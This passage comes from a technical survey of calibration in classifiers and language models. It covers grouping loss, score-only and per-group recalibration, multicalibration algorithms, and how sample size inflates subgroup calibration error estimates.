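| ImageNet-C, snow | 5–44% | 0.009 | 0.030 |
| ImageNet-C, mixed corruptions | 8–41% | 0.003 | 0.016 |
| ImageNet-1K validation | 57–84% | −0.001 | 0.003 |

In the snow test, ConvNeXt Large had the largest estimated grouping loss, although its calibration loss was only 0.002 without any correction. Its confidence typically differed from its accuracy at that confidence by about 4 points, but the true probabilities varied around that accuracy by at least 17 points. A trained network's confidence can therefore be nearly accurate on average and still hide large errors, even if nobody designed the network to do this or adjusted its output.

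Most networks had lower grouping loss estimates with mixed corruptions than with snow. Perez-Lebel and colleagues suggest that different corruptions shift accuracy in opposite directions within the same region, so the differences partly cancel. This would be the same kind of cancellation that lets calibration error miss errors in subgroups, but occurring within each region.

### Little grouping loss on familiar data

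On the ordinary ImageNet-1K pictures, the method found little or no grouping loss in any of the 27 network versions. A shortage of data cannot explain this, because the validation set is larger than ImageNet-R. High accuracy cannot explain it either, because a network that is right 80% of the time could have a grouping loss of up to 0.16.

The result agrees with the bounds in the previous section because the networks had learned from pictures of the same kind. But the test is limited because the tree uses only the features in the next-to-last layer, and training on ImageNet has already adjusted the last layer to make good use of them. If an earlier layer discards the information that distinguishes two subgroups, the tree cannot find them.

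Perez-Lebel and colleagues found the same pattern in BART Large, a language model fine-tuned on questions about five of the ten topics in Yahoo Answers. Given a question and a statement such as "This text is about Science & Mathematics", the model outputs the probability that the statement is true.

| Topics | Accuracy | Calibration loss | Lower bound on grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| The five seen in fine-tuning | 88.2% | 0.026 | 0.000 |
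| The five unseen | 71.1% | 0.091 | 0.015 |

On the unseen topics, the true probabilities varied by at least 12 points among questions with the same score. On the seen topics, the model was miscalibrated but showed no evidence of grouping loss.

These experiments suggest that the hidden errors become large when the test data differ from the training data, not that every network has large ones. The evidence is broad for image networks, but for text it comes from a single model and dataset.

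### Language models that answer questions

Chen, Perez-Lebel and colleagues (2024), in *Reconfidencing LLM Uncertainty from the Grouping Loss Perspective*, applied the estimator to language models that write their own answers. They used YAGO, a database of facts, to generate about 10,000 questions each on people's birth years, companies' founders and songs' composers.

They measured confidence in two ways. In one, the model stated the probability that its answer was correct. In the other, it answered the same question several times, and a second model estimated how much the repeated answers contradicted the original one. The tree used the first model's internal representation of the question as its features.

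Their published Brier scores go above 1, which is possible only in the two-class version, so the figures here are half of theirs:

| Model and type of confidence | Birth years: calibration loss | Birth years: grouping loss | Composers: calibration loss | Composers: grouping loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA-7B, stated | 0.302 | 0.008 | 0.284 | 0.011 |
| Mistral-7B, stated | 0.695 | 0.002 | 0.473 | 0.048 |
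| LLaMA-7B, repeated answers | 0.168 | 0.001 | 0.128 | 0.023 |
| Mistral-7B, repeated answers | 0.007 | 0.001 | 0.019 | 0.005 |

Chen and colleagues conclude that the grouping loss is significant. The composer questions support this, particularly for Mistral-7B's stated confidence, where true probabilities varied by at least 22 points. But calibration loss was larger in every case they tested, often many times larger. The models' main problem was overconfidence, which ECE detects.

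The estimates also depend on correct labels. A separate language model judged whether each answer matched the database. A manual check of 50 judgements found no mistakes, but that sample is too small to rule out an error rate of a few percent. If the judge made more mistakes on some kinds of name than on others, the difference would look like grouping loss.

On the birth-year questions, Mistral-7B's overall reliability diagram was close to the diagonal when confidence was based on repeated answers. But when Chen and colleagues divided the questions by nationality, calibration was satisfactory for Americans and French people and very poor for almost all Indian and Chinese people. The estimated grouping loss was still only about 0.001. Either the affected groups made up a small part of the data, or the tree's regions did not match them.

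### Estimates from 2026

Dey and colleagues studied four small language models, including Llama 3.2 3B and Mistral 7B, by training a second predictor to estimate whether each answer was correct from the model's internal activations and its confidence. They then fitted the best increasing function of the confidence alone to this predictor's output and compared the Brier scores of the two. On 3,270 yes-or-no questions from the BoolQ dataset, the predictor that also used activations had a lower Brier score for all four models, by 0.012 to 0.017. On 1,172 science questions from the ARC dataset, the difference was clear for only one model.

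The difference in Brier score is an indirect estimate of grouping loss, because errors in fitting the increasing function can add to it. On BoolQ, the difference corresponds to a variation of about 11 to 13 points. Part of this variation may come from cancellation between the two predicted classes, "yes" and "no". When Dey and colleagues gave the simpler predictor the chosen answer and the full list of probabilities, the internal activations clearly improved on it for only two of the four models.

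*Epistemic Uncertainty Quantification To Improve Decisions From Black-Box Models* (Melo, Varoquaux and Le Morvan, 2026) introduces estimators of grouping loss that need less data than earlier ones and converge to the correct value as the data grow. It also estimates lower bounds on excess risk, which includes both calibration loss and grouping loss.

In a preregistered study, *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) found that current language models are overconfident on hard tasks and underconfident on the easiest ones. This suggests grouping loss but does not measure it, because the opposite errors count towards grouping loss only if they occur at the same confidence, and comparing average confidence and accuracy by task does not show whether they do.

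### What a lower bound can establish

A clearly positive estimate is strong evidence that accuracy differs among inputs to which the classifier assigns the same confidence. Apart from sampling error, the true grouping loss is at least as large as the estimate. Perez-Lebel and colleagues therefore recommend using the estimate to reject models, and note that identifying models without grouping loss would require an upper bound.

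The decomposition gives an upper bound on grouping loss, but it is usually too high to be useful. Grouping loss and irreducible loss together cannot exceed $a(1-a)$. ConvNeXt Large had an accuracy of 84.1% on ImageNet-1K and a grouping-loss estimate of 0.002, so its true grouping loss could be anywhere from about 0.002 to 0.134, which corresponds to a typical variation in $q$ of 4 to 37 percentage points. The true value depends on how many of the network's mistakes are predictable from the picture, which the estimate does not determine.

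Even if we knew that the grouping loss was small, a small subgroup could still have severe errors, as it could when excess risk is small. Grouping loss also excludes differences that do not appear in the input. In the earlier example of patients with identical records from two hospitals, the decomposition treats the hidden error as irreducible unless the input includes the hospital.

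## What recalibration does to subgroup errors

Recalibration adjusts a trained classifier's confidences using labelled data held out from training. Most methods replace each confidence $s$ with a new value $r(s)$, and they can bring ECE close to zero. But two inputs with the same confidence receive the same new value, even if the classifier is overconfident about one and underconfident about the other.

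### Corrections that use only the confidence

The common methods differ in the curve they fit:

- Platt scaling, for two classes, multiplies the logit by one constant, adds another, and turns the result back into a probability.
- Beta calibration does something similar with $\ln s$ and $\ln(1-s)$, which allows more shapes of curve.
- Histogram binning replaces every confidence in a bin with the accuracy in that bin.
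- Isotonic regression fits a step function that never decreases and chooses the steps from the data.

Suppose the inputs with confidence $s$ come from groups A and B, whose accuracies on those inputs are $a$ and $b$. Recalibration replaces $s$ with $r(s)$ for both groups, so the signed gaps become $a - r(s)$ and $b - r(s)$. These always differ by $a - b$, so recalibration can only move both gaps by the same amount. If the groups are equally large, the average absolute gap is at least $|a-b|/2$. In the earlier example, with accuracies of 0.88 and 0.52, this minimum is 0.18, which is the gap that remained at a confidence of 0.7.

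Grouping loss behaves in a similar way. If $r$ is one-to-one, the inputs that shared a confidence before the correction still share one afterwards, and no others join them. The variance of $q$ among them is therefore the same. If $r$ merges several confidence levels, as histogram binning and isotonic regression do, then

$$\text{GL}_{\text{after}} = \text{GL}_{\text{before}} + E[\operatorname{Var}(c \mid r(S))]$$

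where $c$ is the accuracy at the original confidence. The added term is zero if the merged levels have the same accuracy and positive otherwise. For example, the earlier classifier with confidences of 0.7 and 0.9 is perfectly calibrated and has a grouping loss of 0.01. Replacing both values with 0.8 keeps ECE at zero but doubles the grouping loss to 0.02.

Temperature scaling is a partial exception. It divides every logit by the same number $T$ before the softmax, so a $T$ above 1 lowers the confidences. With two classes, each old confidence maps to a different new one. With more classes, the new confidence also depends on how the remaining probability is spread over the other classes. At $T = 2$, an input with probabilities of 0.58, 0.41 and 0.01 gets a confidence of 0.51, while one with 0.60, 0.20 and 0.20 gets 0.46. Because temperature scaling can change the order of inputs in this way,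 grouping loss can rise or fall. But temperature scaling does not use the subgroup either, so inputs from different groups with the same list of probabilities still receive the same confidence.

### Four datasets before and after correction

A score-only correction can still reduce subgroup errors if the groups differ in confidence. Suppose a classifier has confidence 0.99 and accuracy 0.95 in one group, and confidence 0.90 and accuracy 0.70 in the other. A curve that maps 0.99 to 0.95 and 0.90 to 0.70 removes the calibration error in both groups.

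Kelly and Smyth tested how well such corrections work on four trained models. For each model, they chose one variable and compared several score-only methods with a correction that used it. This correction fits a small decision tree to split the inputs into at most four ranges of the variable, then recalibrates each range separately. The table shows ECE and VECE in percent. Of the score-only methods, it includes the one with the lowest ECE.

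| Model's task | Variable | Uncorrected | Score-only correction | Correction by variable |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Income (Adult) | Age | 20.67 / 20.67 | 1.65 / 9.59 (beta) | 1.64 / 2.11 |
| Sentiment of Yelp reviews | Review length | 1.93 / 1.93 | 1.73 / 0.37 (beta) | 1.70 / 0.23 |
| Response to bank marketing | Age | 4.69 / 4.69 | 2.38 / 2.83 (Platt) | 2.10 / 0.52 |
| Objects in photographs (CIFAR-10H) | Human reaction time | 1.90 / 1.92 | 0.80 / 1.12 (Dirichlet) | 1.18 / 0.86 |

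Dirichlet calibration is the multi-class form of beta calibration. Before recalibration, ECE and VECE are equal or nearly equal because the models are overconfident almost throughout.

On the Adult data, beta calibration cut ECE by over 90% but VECE by only about half. The network made far more mistakes on people around 50 than on younger or older people, but beta calibration lowered its confidence by nearly the same amount at all ages. Afterward, the network was still overconfident for people aged 35 to 65 and had become underconfident for everyone else. At the worst age, the gap between confidence and accuracy was about 23 points.

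On Yelp, by contrast, beta calibration cut the VECE by four fifths without using review length. The corrected confidence depends only on the original confidence, so it could follow the error rate across lengths only because the original confidence already varied with length. The remaining VECE of 0.37% is well below the ECE of 1.73%, so most of the remaining error cancels within each range of lengths. Scaling-binning, which fits a smooth curve and then bins its output, also uses only the original confidence, but it raised both the VECE and the ECE to 4.23%.

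The bank model lies in between. Platt scaling reduced both errors but left the model underconfident at most ages and overconfident for the youngest and oldest customers. On the photographs, correcting by reaction time gave the lowest VECE. However, its ECE was higher than that of Dirichlet calibration, and accuracy was 96.0% instead of 96.9%. Accuracy did not change on the other three datasets.

### One temperature for four domains

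In a recent study of language models, recalibration created the cancellation. Yan and Guo (2026), in *Chinese Decision*, trained Chinese models to choose among 2 to 16 listed answers. A model reads the question once and assigns each answer a probability, the largest of which is its confidence. The test questions are general, medical, legal or financial.

Yan and Guo fitted a single temperature of 1.108 for their smallest model, which has 0.8 billion parameters, using 1,993 held-out questions. They measured ECE on the same test predictions with and without this temperature, using 15 confidence bins. The temperature lowered ECE over all questions from 1.07% to 0.28%, but raised it from 0.17% to 1.13% on medical questions and from 1.50% to 3.06% on financial ones.

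Before the correction, the model was overconfident by 3.0 points on general questions and right on average on medical ones. Any single temperature had to be a compromise between the two. The one they fitted roughly halved the general overconfidence and made the model underconfident on medical questions. The signed gaps, weighted by the number of questions, nearly cancel:

| Domain | Questions | ECE before | ECE after | Signed gap after (points) | Contribution to overall gap |
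|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| General | 96,922 | 3.03% | 1.69% | −1.4 | −0.45 |
| Medical | 200,000 | 0.17% | 1.13% | +1.1 | +0.72 |
| Legal | 4,300 | 5.70% | 4.03% | between −4.0 and +4.0 | between −0.06 and +0.06 |
| Finance | 3,600 | 1.50% | 3.06% | +2.0 | +0.02 |
| All | 304,822 | 1.07% | 0.28% | about +0.3 | |

The range for legal questions comes from their ECE, since a signed gap cannot be larger than the ECE. There are too few legal questions for the exact gap to matter much. The overall gap of about 0.3 points agrees with the ECE of 0.28%.

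The average of the four domains' ECEs, weighted by size, rose from 1.17% before the correction to 1.37% after it, even though the overall ECE fell by three quarters. Before the correction, the overall ECE was 1.07%, close to the 1.17% average, so little of the domains' error was cancelling out. The temperature was fitted to minimize the negative log-likelihood, which fell only from 0.4323 to 0.4312.

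The medical increase is more certain than the financial one, because the uncertainty in medical accuracy is only about 0.2 points. For the 3,600 financial questions, the uncertainty is between one and two points, so the 2.0-point gap could partly be chance. The pattern also depends on the model. ECE fell in every domain for the model with 2 billion parameters, and rose only in finance for the one with 4 billion. In a second set of three models, which also extract names and other details from text, medical ECE rose for all three. The largest of these had the lowest overall ECE of any model, 0.14%, but its medical ECE rose from 0.16% to 0.90%.

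### A separate correction for each group

Yan and Guo recommend fitting one temperature per domain when the domain is known at the time of use. The correction by age on the Adult data likewise adjusts each group separately. Two inputs with the same original confidence can then receive different recalibrated confidences if they belong to different groups.

Each curve is then fitted to less data. Kelly and Smyth used 2,500 people to correct the Adult model and required each age range to contain at least a tenth of them. In a range with 250 people and an accuracy of 79%, the measured accuracy has a standard error of about 2.6 points. On the bank data, where the smallest permitted range had 100 customers, the standard error is over 3 points. A correction fitted to so few people can add as much error as it removes. One safeguard is to penalise a group's curve for departing from the overall one.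 *Clustered Calibration* (Lavi, Shapira and Rappoport, 2025) does this for groups found by clustering.

Someone must also choose which variable to correct by. After Kelly and Smyth corrected the Adult model by age, most of its error for years of education and weekly working hours remained. Its VECE fell from 9.95% after beta calibration to 8.53% for education, and from 7.94% to 6.02% for working hours.

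Separate recalibration curves can conflict when groups overlap. If women and people over 65 each have their own curve, a 70-year-old woman has two corrected confidences. Fitting a curve for every combination of attributes would give her only one, but the number of combinations grows quickly with the number of attributes, and many contain few people.

### Multicalibration

Multicalibration handles overlapping groups by seeking one set of confidences that is calibrated in all of them at once. Hébert-Johnson, Kim and colleagues introduced it as a standard of fairness in *Calibration for the (Computationally-Identifiable) Masses* (2017). They were concerned, for instance, about a lender that gives every member of a poor community the same low probability of repaying a loan. Those predictions can be calibrated for the community as a whole but too low for its creditworthy members.

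Their definition concerns the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, which here is whether the classifier's prediction is correct. Given a collection $\mathcal{C}$ of groups and a tolerance $\alpha$, the confidences are $\alpha$-multicalibrated if

$$\bigl| E[\,q(X) \mid X \in G,\ S = v\,] - v \bigr| \le \alpha \quad \text{for every group } G \in \mathcal{C} \text{ and every confidence } v$$

The definition allows exceptions for up to a fraction $\alpha$ of each group's members, because some confidence levels may have too few members to check.

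A weaker condition, multiaccuracy, requires average confidence to match accuracy in each group overall, but not at each confidence level. For groups that do not overlap, exact multiaccuracy is the same as a VECE of zero. The earlier classifier, whose ECE and VECE by group were both zero despite errors of 0.1, is multiaccurate but not multicalibrated for any tolerance below 0.1.

*Low-Degree Multicalibration* (Gopalan, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proposes conditions between multiaccuracy and full multicalibration, which weight each error by a power of the confidence. In group A of that example, accuracy is 0.1 above the confidence at 0.7 and 0.1 below it at 0.9. The plain average of the errors is zero, but weighting them by confidence gives $(0.7 \times 0.1 - 0.9 \times 0.1)/2 = -0.01$, which exposes the miscalibration. These conditions matter most when the whole list of class probabilities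 has to be multicalibrated, because the data needed then grows exponentially with the number of classes for full multicalibration but only polynomially for the intermediate conditions.

### The algorithm on a small example

The algorithm of Hébert-Johnson and colleagues starts from any set of confidences and searches for a group and a confidence level where accuracy and confidence differ by more than the tolerance. It sets the confidence of the inputs in that group at that level to the classifier's accuracy on them, then searches again. When no such combination is left, the confidences are multicalibrated.

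The following example uses a version, described in *Reasoning-Aware Multicalibrated Reliability Predictors for Language Models* (Fedorova, Morosini and Podimata, 2026), that always makes the most valuable correction first. A correction's value is $w g^2$, where $w$ is the share of all inputs it affects and $g$ is the gap.

Suppose a classifier diagnoses equal numbers of older women, younger women, older men and younger men, always with a confidence of 0.7. It is right 40% of the time for older women and 80% of the time for everyone else, so its overall accuracy is 0.7 and its ECE is zero. The three groups in the collection are women, older people, and all patients. The last column shows the average squared distance between the confidence and the true probability.

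| Step | Patients corrected | Older women | Younger women | Older men | Younger men | Squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| True probability | | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | |
| Start | | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.030 |
| 1 | Women at 0.7 | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.025 |
| 2 | Older people at 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.6 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.015 |
| 3 | Women at 0.6 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.7 | 0.7 | 0.005 |
| 4 | All patients at 0.7 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

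Women and older people both have an accuracy of 0.6, so at the start the two corrections are equally valuable and the algorithm can begin with either. Step 1 lowers the confidence for women to 0.6, which is right for women on average. But the only older people with a confidence of 0.6 are now the women, and their accuracy is 0.4. Step 2 corrects their confidence. The only women still at 0.6 are then the younger ones, whose accuracy is 0.8, so step 3 has to correct women again. The algorithm ends up with the right value for older women even though nobody listed them as a group.

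Correcting a gap of $g$ on a fraction $w$ of the inputs lowers the squared error by exactly $w g^2$. If every correction affects at least 1% of the inputs and closes a gap of at least 0.1, each one lowers the squared error by at least 0.0001. Since squared error can't fall below zero, a process that starts at 0.03 must end after at most 300 corrections.

The same fact means that multicalibration need not make predictions less accurate. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues prove that, for any predictor, there is a multicalibrated one whose squared error is higher by less than $6\alpha$. They also show that any substantial change the procedure makes to the predictions improves them.

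### How much data multicalibration needs

In practice, the accuracies in the table have to come from a sample. The algorithm decides which inputs to examine next on the basis of earlier results from the same sample, so it can start to correct chance differences. Hébert-Johnson and colleagues limit this by adding carefully chosen noise to the measurements, a technique from research on data privacy. The number of examples their method needs is then of the order

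$$\frac{\log |\mathcal{C}|}{\alpha^{11/2}\, \gamma^{3/2}}$$

where $|\mathcal{C}|$ is the number of groups and $\gamma$ is the smallest group's share of the population. With $\alpha$ and $\gamma$ both 0.1, this is ten million times the logarithm, before any constant factor. Halving the tolerance multiplies it by about 45. This is what suffices in the worst case, and real datasets can need far less.

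Adding groups requires comparatively little extra data. With 20 yes-or-no attributes, one can define 77,520 groups by fixing the values of four. Going from 10 groups to 77,520 makes the logarithm of the number of groups only about five times as large, provided that no group is smaller than $\gamma$. Running time, however, grows in proportion to the number of groups.

### When it helps in practice

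Hansen and colleagues ran multicalibration algorithms more than 40,000 times on tabular data, with 10 to 20 overlapping groups per dataset, and compared them with simpler corrections. Their results include clear cases in which a score-only correction fixed the ECE and left the group errors. The table gives some of their figures for overall ECE, followed by ECE in the worst group:

| Model and data | Uncorrected | Isotonic regression | Original multicalibration algorithm |
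|---|---|---|---|
| Decision tree, medical spending (MEPS) | 0.067 / 0.261 | 0.014 / 0.196 | 0.019 / 0.122 |
| Naive Bayes, medical spending | 0.277 / 0.544 | 0.019 / 0.128 | 0.019 / 0.122 |
| Neural network, medical spending | 0.022 / 0.106 | 0.020 / 0.108 | 0.019 / 0.122 |
| ResNet-56, Amazon reviews | 0.039 / 0.094 | 0.005 / 0.079 | 0.015 / 0.059 |
| DistilBERT, online comments | 0.021 / 0.065 | 0.002 / 0.032 | 0.013 / 0.047 |

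For the Amazon reviews model, isotonic regression cut the overall ECE by seven-eighths but the worst group's ECE by only a sixth. Multicalibration did better for that group, though accuracy fell from 86.7% to 84.8%. For naive Bayes, a simple method whose probabilities are often extreme, isotonic regression achieved nearly all of the improvement in the worst group. For the online comments model, isotonic regression did better than multicalibration.

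Multicalibration did not help the simple neural network tested on medical spending data, as was the case in most tests of such networks. The algorithm's three results on that dataset are identical, each with an accuracy of 83.5%. This is probably because the best setting used all the training data for the correction and left none for the model, so the choice of model made no difference.

Multicalibration uses labelled examples that could otherwise train the classifier. On a dataset of mortgage applications, Hansen and colleagues obtained the lowest worst-group error for a neural network by reserving 40% of the data for the correction, and the highest accuracy by reserving 10%. Accuracy was about two points lower with 40% reserved than with 10%. They also found the original multicalibration algorithm very sensitive to its settings. *Augmented Feature Boosting for Multicalibration* (2026) attributes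 part of the difficulty to these algorithms rounding predictions to a fixed set of values at every step.

MCGrad, the method Meta uses, avoids both the rounding and the list of groups. Its user names only the features that matter, such as age and country. The method then fits a series of small decision trees to the model's remaining errors, using those features and the model's prediction as inputs. The trees can therefore find a combination such as "over 65, with a prediction above 0.8". Since changing the predictions can create new errors, as in the small example, MCGrad repeats the procedure with the new predictions until the loss on held-out data stops falling. On one census dataset this took 35 rounds.

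Tax and colleagues, most of whom work at Meta, tested MCGrad on 11 public datasets. They scored each method by the strongest statistical evidence of miscalibration in any one of many groups. MCGrad reduced this score by 56% on average, compared with 10% for isotonic regression and 1% for the original algorithm. The comparison with the original algorithm favours MCGrad, because the original algorithm was given a short list of groups and then judged on many others. On the listed groups alone, MCGrad reduced the score by 54% and the original algorithm by 36%.

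In live comparisons at Meta, MCGrad did significantly better than Platt scaling for 24 of 27 models. But in a second trial with 65 models, ECE rose by at least 26% for the worst-affected tenth of them. Tax and colleagues examined a sample of the models that got worse and mostly found mistakes in how engineers had set up the data, such as training and test sets drawn from different populations.

### Errors inside a corrected group

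Multicalibration does not guarantee calibration for subgroups outside its collection. If half of the older women in the small example had a true probability of 0.1 and the other half 0.7, the algorithm would still stop at 0.4 for all of them. The opposite errors would cancel within the corrected group, as they first did in the whole population.

Fedorova and colleagues found this in predictions of whether answers by Qwen3-8B, a language model, were correct. They had corrected the confidences by topic. Among computer-security questions with a corrected confidence between 70% and 80%, the average confidence was 76.1% and the accuracy 74.7%. They then divided the answers according to the reasoning that the model had written out beforehand:

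| Model's written reasoning | Answers | Average confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Considers several plausible answers | 34 | 75.6% | 50.0% |
| Does not | 53 | 76.4% | 90.6% |

That example was chosen as an illustration and its numbers are small, but results on whole test sets show the same pattern. Fedorova and colleagues had another language model answer yes-or-no questions about each piece of reasoning, such as whether the reasoning expressed uncertainty or revised an earlier claim, and used the answers to define further groups. On MMLU, a broad set of exam questions, the Brier score was 0.137 after histogram binning, 0.127 after correction by topic, and 0.112 after correction by topic and reasoning. Across four sets of questions, adding the reasoning groups lowered the score by 4.5% to 15.0%.

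Correcting by reasoning alone also left less calibration error within topics than histogram binning did on all four sets, although it never used the topics. In many topics, the model's confidence was too high when its reasoning expressed uncertainty and too low when it did not. Correcting for one kind of group can therefore improve calibration in another when both reflect the same underlying error. On the Adult data, by contrast, correcting by age had done little to improve calibration within education groups.

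Fedorova and colleagues prove that adding groups can lower the Brier score only if the new groups allow a more valuable correction at some step or reveal an error that remains after correcting for the original groups. Even then, they note, improvement is not guaranteed. The corrections also depend on where the labelled data came from, as each predictor did best on the set of questions used to fit it.

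## Finding the affected subgroups

If the dataset records the variable that defines an affected subgroup, plotting accuracy and confidence against that variable is often enough to reveal the error. Otherwise, one has to search the inputs for regions where accuracy and confidence differ, and in noisy data some of the differences found will be due to chance.

### Plots and rankings for known variables

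Kelly and Smyth trained a neural network on 49,000 patient records to predict cardiovascular disease, then recalibrated it with Platt scaling. On 15,000 test records, its ECE was 0.74% and its reliability diagram was close to the diagonal. But the network was underconfident by five percentage points or more for younger patients and clearly overconfident for older ones. Its VECE by age, the average absolute gap between confidence and accuracy across ages, was 2.04%.

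They found this pattern with a variable-based calibration plot, which takes three steps:

1. For each test prediction, record the actual error (1 if the prediction was wrong, 0 if it was right) and the predicted error, $1-s$.
2. Fit a smooth curve to each of the two quantities as a function of the variable. Kelly and Smyth use LOESS, which fits a small regression around each point and gives the nearest observations the most weight.
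3. Add 95% confidence bars to both curves.

The classifier is overconfident wherever the actual error is higher than the predicted error. Kelly and Smyth plot errors instead of accuracies because differences are easier to grasp that way when accuracy is high. A rise in error from 2% to 4% is more striking than the same change expressed as a fall in accuracy from 98% to 96%.

With many variables, one can compute VECE for each and start with the largest. Kelly and Smyth did this for their income network on the Adult data, after beta calibration:

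| Variable | VECE | Largest gap at any value |
|---|---|---|
| Years of education | 9.95% | 20.13% |
| Age | 9.59% | 23.44% |
| Weekly working hours | 7.94% | 18.21% |
| Census weight | 5.06% | 12.08% |

Education ranks first by average gap and age by largest gap. The largest gap is a less reliable guide because it depends on the point where two estimated curves are furthest apart, and there may be few people near that point. Kelly and Smyth warn that the largest gap is hard to estimate from small samples.

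### Reliability diagrams by group

A plot against age averages over all the confidences at each age, so errors at high and low confidence can cancel. Drawing a separate reliability diagram for each age group avoids this. Feng, Gossmann and colleagues (2023), in *Is this model reliable for everyone?*, trained a model to predict whether patients at a San Francisco hospital would die within a year. Diagrams by age showed that the model underestimated the risk for patients under 60 whose predicted risk was above 40%. Because this group depends on both age and predicted risk, neither a plot against age nor an overall reliability diagram would isolate it.

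To compare many groups, one can compute the binned ECE within each group $G$ and report the largest value, the worst-group ECE:

$$\text{ECE}_{\text{worst}} = \max_{G} \sum_{m=1}^{M} \frac{|B_m \cap G|}{|G|}\, \bigl| \text{acc}(B_m \cap G) - \text{conf}(B_m \cap G) \bigr|$$

Hansen and colleagues used this measure in their multicalibration experiments. Unlike VECE by group, it does not let errors in different confidence bins cancel. But its value depends heavily on how many predictions each group contains.

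### Why small groups look badly calibrated

Suppose a classifier is perfectly calibrated for a group of 100 people. Its predictions fall evenly into ten bins, and its accuracy is near 0.8 in all of them. Each bin has only 10 predictions, so its measured accuracy has a standard error of $\sqrt{0.8 \times 0.2/10} \approx 0.13$. Some bins will have more correct predictions than expected and others fewer. ECE takes the absolute value of each bin's gap between confidence and accuracy, so these chance differences add up instead of cancelling.

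For a normally distributed error, the average absolute value is $\sqrt{2/\pi}$, or about 0.8, times the standard error. With $n$ predictions in $M$ equally full bins and an accuracy of about $a$, chance alone therefore produces an ECE of roughly

$$\sqrt{\frac{2}{\pi}}\,\sqrt{\frac{a(1-a)M}{n}}$$

| Predictions in the group | Predictions per bin | ECE from chance alone |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 10 | 0.10 |
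| 1,000 | 100 | 0.03 |
| 10,000 | 1,000 | 0.01 |

The true ECE is zero in every row.

Sadatsafavi, Rezaeianzadeh and Sadatsafavi (2026), in *Simple, general strategies for correcting the upward bias of calibration summaries*, call this effect folding, because taking absolute values folds the negative half of the error distribution onto the positive half. They study smoothed calibration curves instead of bins, but the mechanism is the same. The inflation is greatest when the true error is close to zero. In their illustration, a true gap of 0.010 measures 0.025 on average, while a true gap of 0.045 measures 0.047 on average.

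*Mitigating Bias in Calibration Error Estimation* (Roelofs, Cain and colleagues, 2022) found the same pattern in simulations. They drew a million samples of 200 predictions each from a perfectly calibrated model whose confidences resembled those of a 110-layer ResNet on CIFAR-10. With 15 equal-width bins, the measured calibration error was consistently well above zero.

A small group can appear worse calibrated than a large one even when there is no real difference. *Towards unraveling calibration biases in medical image analysis* (2023) describes a case in which unequal sample sizes alone made a model appear better calibrated for light-skinned than for dark-skinned people on most measures. For this reason, *meval* (2025), a toolbox for evaluating medical models, treats ECE as unsuitable for comparing subgroups.

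### Correcting for chance

Roelofs and colleagues recommend bins that hold equal numbers of predictions, which gave less biased estimates than bins of equal width. One of the two best estimators they tested for root-mean-square calibration error subtracts the expected effect of chance from each bin's squared gap, much like the correction used for grouping loss. Suppose a bin has 10 predictions with an average confidence of 0.8, and 7 are correct. The squared gap is 0.01, but the correction is $0.7 \times 0.3/9 \approx 0.023$, so the gap is not evidence of miscalibration. If 700 of 1,000 predictions were correct at the same average confidence, the correction would be only 0.0002, much smaller than the squared gap.

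Their own estimator, ECE-sweep, keeps adding equal-count bins as long as accuracy rises with confidence from each bin to the next. The subtraction method was more accurate for perfectly calibrated models, while ECE-sweep was more accurate for miscalibrated ones.

For absolute gaps, Sadatsafavi and colleagues estimate the true error by finding the value that would, after the expected inflation, produce the measured error on average. If the measured error is no larger than chance alone would produce, they set the estimate to zero. The measured ECE of 0.10 for the group of 100 would become about zero. In their simulations, the version of the method that shrinks the whole curve by a single factor removed the most bias, but it could make estimates slightly less accurate when there was little bias to remove.

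These methods correct the average error of the estimate but not its random variation, so comparing groups also requires confidence intervals. *The Calibrated Deepfake Trust Score (CDTS)* (2026) reports an audit of programs that detect deepfake videos of people. A corrected estimator cut the measured calibration error of every subgroup by a factor of two to four, and all the intervals for the difference between the worst subgroup and the whole population then included zero. The audit therefore gives no evidence of unequal calibration, but because the test data covered only 70 people, it could easily have missed moderate differences.

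A group's signed gap, the difference between its mean confidence and its accuracy, is simpler to estimate than its ECE because it avoids the upward bias that ECE gets from taking absolute values of noisy gaps. For 100 predictions with an accuracy of 0.8, the 95% interval extends about 8 percentage points either side of the measured gap. However, overconfidence at some confidence levels can cancel underconfidence at others in the signed gap.

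Checking many groups also makes false alarms more likely. If a classifier is calibrated for 20 separate groups and we test each at the 5% level, the chance of at least one false alarm is $1 - 0.95^{20}$, or 64%. The simplest remedy is to divide the 5% by the number of tests, which makes the intervals about 1.5 times as wide for 20 groups and about twice as wide for 1,000.

The required width grows slowly as groups are added, with the square root of the logarithm of their number. Futami and Ishida (2026), in *Unified Approach for Weakly Supervised Multicalibration*, prove a similar rate for estimating the largest gap, weighted by group size, over a finite set of groups and confidence bins. Their result holds even when only positive cases are labelled, if the overall share of positive cases is known.

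### Searching without a list of groups

The affected inputs may not match any recorded variable. The decision tree used to compute the lower bound on grouping loss can also be used to search for them, and Kobalczyk and van der Schaar propose a smoother search. Their method needs only the inputs, the classifier's confidence in each prediction, and whether each prediction was correct.

1. **Compute residuals.** The residual of a prediction is $r = y - s$, where $y$ is 1 if it was correct and 0 if not. At confidence 0.8, a correct prediction has a residual of +0.2 and a wrong one −0.8. Averaged over many similar inputs, residuals estimate the signed gap.
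2. **Learn a representation.** A small neural network $\phi$ turns each input into a list of numbers, so that every input becomes a point in space. For a language model, $\phi$ starts from the model's internal activations at the end of the question.
3. **Average nearby residuals.** The estimated error at $x$ is a weighted average, in which closer inputs count for more:

$$\hat\delta(x) = \frac{\sum_i K(x, x_i)\, r_i}{\sum_i K(x, x_i)}, \qquad K(x, x_i) = \exp\left(-\frac{\|\phi(x) - \phi(x_i)\|^2}{\sigma^2}\right)$$

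4. **Train the representation.** Training adjusts $\phi$ to make the average of $\hat\delta(x)^2$ as large as possible, subject to a penalty on neighbourhoods that contain too few inputs.

Suppose all inputs have confidence 0.8, and the true probability is 0.9 for half of them and 0.7 for the other half. If every neighbourhood mixes the two kinds equally, the residuals in each neighbourhood average to about zero. If $\phi$ separates the two kinds, the local averages are +0.1 and −0.1, and their mean square is 0.01. Maximising the mean square therefore favours a $\phi$ that separates inputs with opposite errors.

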